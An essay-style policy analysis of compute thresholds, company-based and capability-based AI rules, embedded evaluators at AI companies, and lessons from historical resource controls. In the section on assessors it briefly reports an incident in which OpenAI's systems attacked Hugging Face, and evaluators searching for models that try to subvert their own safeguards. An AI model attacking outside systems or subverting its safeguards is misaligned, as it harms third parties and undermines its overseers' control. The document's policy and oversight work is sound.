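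Governments and companies disagree about whether to raise or lower thresholds. France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies, while Anthropic wants California to lower its threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons for both. Regulators might lower a threshold because training has become more efficient, or raise it because models above it turn out to be fairly safe or many small developers begin to cross it.

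The EU's number dates from 2023. To keep catching models of the same ability after three years, at Ho and colleagues' central rate of sixfold a year, it would have to fall to:

10²⁵ ÷ 6³ = 4.6 × 10²² operations

A hundred H100 chips could complete such a run in about two weeks, so the law would apply to many university laboratories. Even if efficiency rose only 3.5-fold a year, the run would take those chips about ten weeks. The Commission could instead try to cover only the largest models. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing fourfold a year, and a threshold that rose at the same rate would now be 6.4 × 10²⁶. That would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026.

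*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that a panel of experts revise the limits regularly. A panel could keep a threshold from going out of date through neglect, but it would still have to choose between a number that covers too many developers and one that misses capable models.

### Rules based on the developer

A law can regulate companies based on their size rather than the compute used to train each model. California's $500 million revenue test does this only for developers that have also trained a model above the state's compute threshold. A fully company-based law would drop the compute threshold. If it covered every company that spent more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI, it would cover Anthropic, which now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter, after about nine days of spending, however little compute each of its models took.

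Such a law could also cover experiments and models that a company uses only internally. Some of this is already possible. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's rules may apply to models that a company never releases. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside each company.

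Rules could also use measures other than spending and revenue. Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI and how well people can oversee the AI agents. The European Commission's research centre has studied a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

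A revenue test misses a well-funded start-up with nothing on sale, and companies can avoid it by dividing their work among affiliates unless the law combines the affiliates' revenue. A spending test misses imitators that keep their spending low. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $200 million, so a company that did one a year and little else would stay far below $1 billion. If electricity or skilled people became the bottleneck, the leading companies would probably spend heavily on those instead, and a law based on total spending would still cover them, but it would fail if dangerous AI became cheap to develop.

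### Rules based on capabilities

Testing a model comes closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about, and the result does not depend on which input was scarce when the developer trained it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of models cross the threshold, the unit would have about one person for each.

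The EU uses evidence about capabilities mainly to check models that already exceed the compute threshold. A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model lacks the relevant abilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is a sensible way to exempt harmless models, but the EU has been slower to prepare for dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate these itself, but the note that LexisNexis described postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria would matter most if compute became a poor guide to risk.

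Heim and Koessler accepted that tests track risk better than compute does but still wanted compute as the first filter because nobody can test a model before it exists. Test results also go out of date, since improvements made after the main training run can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute, according to estimates Heim and Koessler cited. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* prefers compute because tests can also fail to reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for.

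When compute determines which models are tested, a dangerous model that falls below the threshold goes untested, however good the tests are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. A law can miss fewer models by using more than one trigger. For example, if a compute threshold caught 70 percent of dangerous models and a spending rule caught 60 percent, and their errors were independent, a law that applied when either was met would catch 88 percent (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). The real figure would be lower, because both miss models that are cheap to train.

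Companies could also set limits for themselves. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that each company adopt limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Tying the limit to progress in safety is better than using a fixed number, but no government could enforce the promise.

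### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still using it internally, and because much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outside evaluators ran these tests.

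In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some relevant facts, including details of its compute and training, so it lets outsiders examine them and report their conclusions. Anthropic can require redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests without payment. Goodfire will study what happens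 inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

These terms are narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One researcher complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

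Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. The point about authority is the strongest, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The charge that METR is too friendly is harder to defend after its November report, in which METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence.

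Assessors could be especially useful if the bottleneck moves, because they can see what is holding up a company's research before it shows up in public data. But governments do not automatically receive assessors' findings. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could give them to regulators too, and stop companies from ending an assessment early.

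### Should compute stay at the centre?

Compute is the only major input to AI that outsiders can measure without the developer's help. Cloud companies, for example, can check how much computing a customer has used without seeing its code. The other three designs depend on company accounts, access to models or permission to enter the building, and a rival state could refuse to provide any of these.

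Control is also easier before a model exists. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. A government that waits until a dangerous model exists would have to watch far smaller groups of chips.

Compute may also matter more to research than METR suggested when it attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. He used this model:

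progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli estimates that if AI doubles research labour, progress rises by 46 percent, and that if research compute doubles too, progress also doubles. He concludes that regulators should limit research compute. His equation assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. That assumption is halfway between two models, and Whitfill and Wu could not choose one over the other, so his estimate is uncertain. It still supports looking at a company's total compute instead of its largest training run.

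Controls can be worth having even if they will eventually fail. If AI that can do most AI research arrives within ten years, controls that last ten years may cover the period when governments have to decide what to allow. But governments also have to use that time well. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the decisive period comes within ten years, an 80 percent chance that the controls last until then, and a 50 percent chance that governments use the time well. The chance that the controls work is then 24 percent. That could justify a precaution with few downsides, but how governments use the time matters as much as when the decisive period comes and whether the controls last. The uranium trust may have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or two, but the talks on international control still deadlocked.

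Barnett adds that better algorithms would keep weakening a compute limit, so a lasting halt would also require limits on AI research. He says preserving the option would cost relatively little today. Restricting research would cost far more and be much harder to verify.

The case against compute-based rules is strongest when officials use a fixed amount of compute to measure danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It also notes that fine-tuning, which can change what a model will do, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

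Thresholds can also burden developers of large but harmless models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues in response that only a few companies can train models above 10²⁶ operations, and that compliance would be a small part of their costs. This argument is convincing for California's threshold but less so for the EU's, which is a tenth as high.

The objection that controls create groups that resist their removal applies more to export controls. American restrictions have brought Huawei customers, so it has a reason to want Beijing to keep Nvidia out even if Washington lifts them. Similarly, American uranium miners won protection from foreign ore after the government had paid them to produce a surplus.

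Most of these objections concern thresholds for single models. They are good reasons to give domestic laws additional triggers based on spending and capabilities, but weaker reasons to stop tracking chips, because no other input gives governments a comparable way to check on a rival.

### Four precautions from the earlier bets

A rule should have a review date, and preferably lapse unless lawmakers renew it. Britain kept restricting rubber exports for about three years after its leverage had faded, and the Bureau of Mines kept buying helium for years after the glut was obvious. Compute thresholds go out of date so quickly that two years is a long time between reviews. American officials constantly revised their stockpile goals but still kept tannin for cavalry saddles into the 1990s, so reviewers also have to check whether the resource still matters.

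Governments should control the step that is hardest to copy. Control of uranium lasted longer at enrichment plants than at mines, and China's hold on rare earths lasted longer in separation and magnet-making than in mining. In AI, lithography machines and advanced memory are harder to copy than finished chips. Barnett expects tracking new chip production to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

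Insurance and leverage need separate rules and separate tests of success. The uranium trust secured ore for American plants but could not keep it from the Soviet Union, so a single verdict on the trust would be misleading. This advice rests on that one case, and the Bengal saltpeter monopoly is evidence against it, since the monopoly served both purposes for about 110 years. Separate rules would still be useful for AI, because a chip registry meant for safety would work better if buyers did not expect Washington to use it to cut off their supply.

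Finally, a government should estimate the drawbacks of ending a policy before it adopts one. Helium provides the only evidence that the terms of an exit can do harm. Congress set the sale price to repay an old debt, which distorted the world market. Ending some compute policies is much easier to reverse than ending others. Heim and Koessler advise that officials be able to remove compute-based precautions that prove unnecessary, and a legislature could later restore them. Relaxing an export control is harder to reverse because the seller cannot recall the chips.
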